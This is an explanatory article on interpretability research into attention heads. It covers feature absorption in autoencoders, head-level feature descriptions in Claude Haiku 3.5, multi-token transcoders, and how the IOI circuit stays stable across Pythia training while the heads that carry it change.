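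Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another problem, *absorption*, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for cities might stay inactive on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature already encodes that Paris is a city. The city feature would then seem to depend on context, even if the model represented every city the same way. They also report that autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on random and trained models, so a clear label doesn't show that the model learned to use the feature.

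### Describing heads by what they do to features

Features can help describe a head even if the head remains the unit. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows where a head attends in a wide range of text and which features explain its attention. They used it to study Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

One early attention head, already known to help measure the width of a line of text, also connects the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. The queries, keys and outputs for these three behaviours form separate clusters, so three smaller units would probably be more stable than the head. But even the behaviour with years is narrower than the researchers expected, as the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

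A second head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. It does related things in sentiment classification and dialogue, but different features are active in each case, so dividing the head by feature would give many units. But the head's key matrix maps these different features to similar keys, and the head then copies whatever it attends to. In all these cases, it may be copying content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one function, but don't yet have a precise enough description to test this.

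A third head seems less erratic when researchers describe it using features instead of words. They gave it sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them is foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had added features related to Zambia. This was also a match between a country and something foreign to it, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The description still doesn't cover everything the head does.

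### Groups of heads

The right unit might also be larger than a head. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained *multi-token transcoders*, whose features can combine attention patterns from several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often. In another experiment, an autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained separately.

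These preliminary results suggest that groups of heads can give a shorter description of what attention does, but they don't test whether each group keeps one function. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues say they still have no confirmed example of a feature spread across several heads in a real language model.

They also point out that each transcoder feature of this kind writes in only one direction. A head that copies many different words has to write in many directions, so the transcoder divides one operation into many features. This division comes from the transcoder's design and may not correspond to separate functions in the model.

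### When the algorithm stays and the parts change

The steps of an algorithm may stay the same even when different components carry them out. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Later, head 5.9 lost its successor behaviour just as head 11.0 showed more of it, but the model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady.

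One study used path patching to check whether the algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) changed during training. For each step of the algorithm, it divided the effect of ablating the heads thought to perform that step by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same stage. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50% and stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed.

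This is good evidence that the same steps remained important while the heads changed. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same, because Tigges and colleagues selected heads at each checkpoint by testing for the roles they expected. They also caution that they studied simple tasks in one family of models, and that harder tasks may allow more algorithms.

Heads also differ between separately trained models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that middle-layer heads varied most between training runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. Different heads may therefore produce similar information, but similar activations don't prove that the models use the same algorithm.

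*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) argues that the algorithm itself can change between kinds of arithmetic problem. In activation patching experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the patterns of important heads were similar within each class of problem and very different between classes. But different heads can perform the same steps, so the patterns alone don't show that the algorithms differ, and the paper leaves working out the algorithms to later research.

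Even a stable algorithm is of limited help to someone who wants to monitor or edit a particular component. For example, partway through training, a monitor on head 4.6 would have stopped detecting name moving, although the model still performed that step.

A unit's size doesn't determine whether its function is stable, so researchers have to test each candidate. They can describe what a head does and what its proposed parts do, then compare how well the descriptions predict the results of interventions on new kinds of text. They should also count the descriptions each account needs, since it is easier to fit the data with a separate description for every small part. The line-width head would be a good place to start, and Luger and colleagues suggest splitting it into three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether the three together reproduce the original output. If they do, researchers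 can test whether each new head keeps its single function on text they didn't use to make the split.
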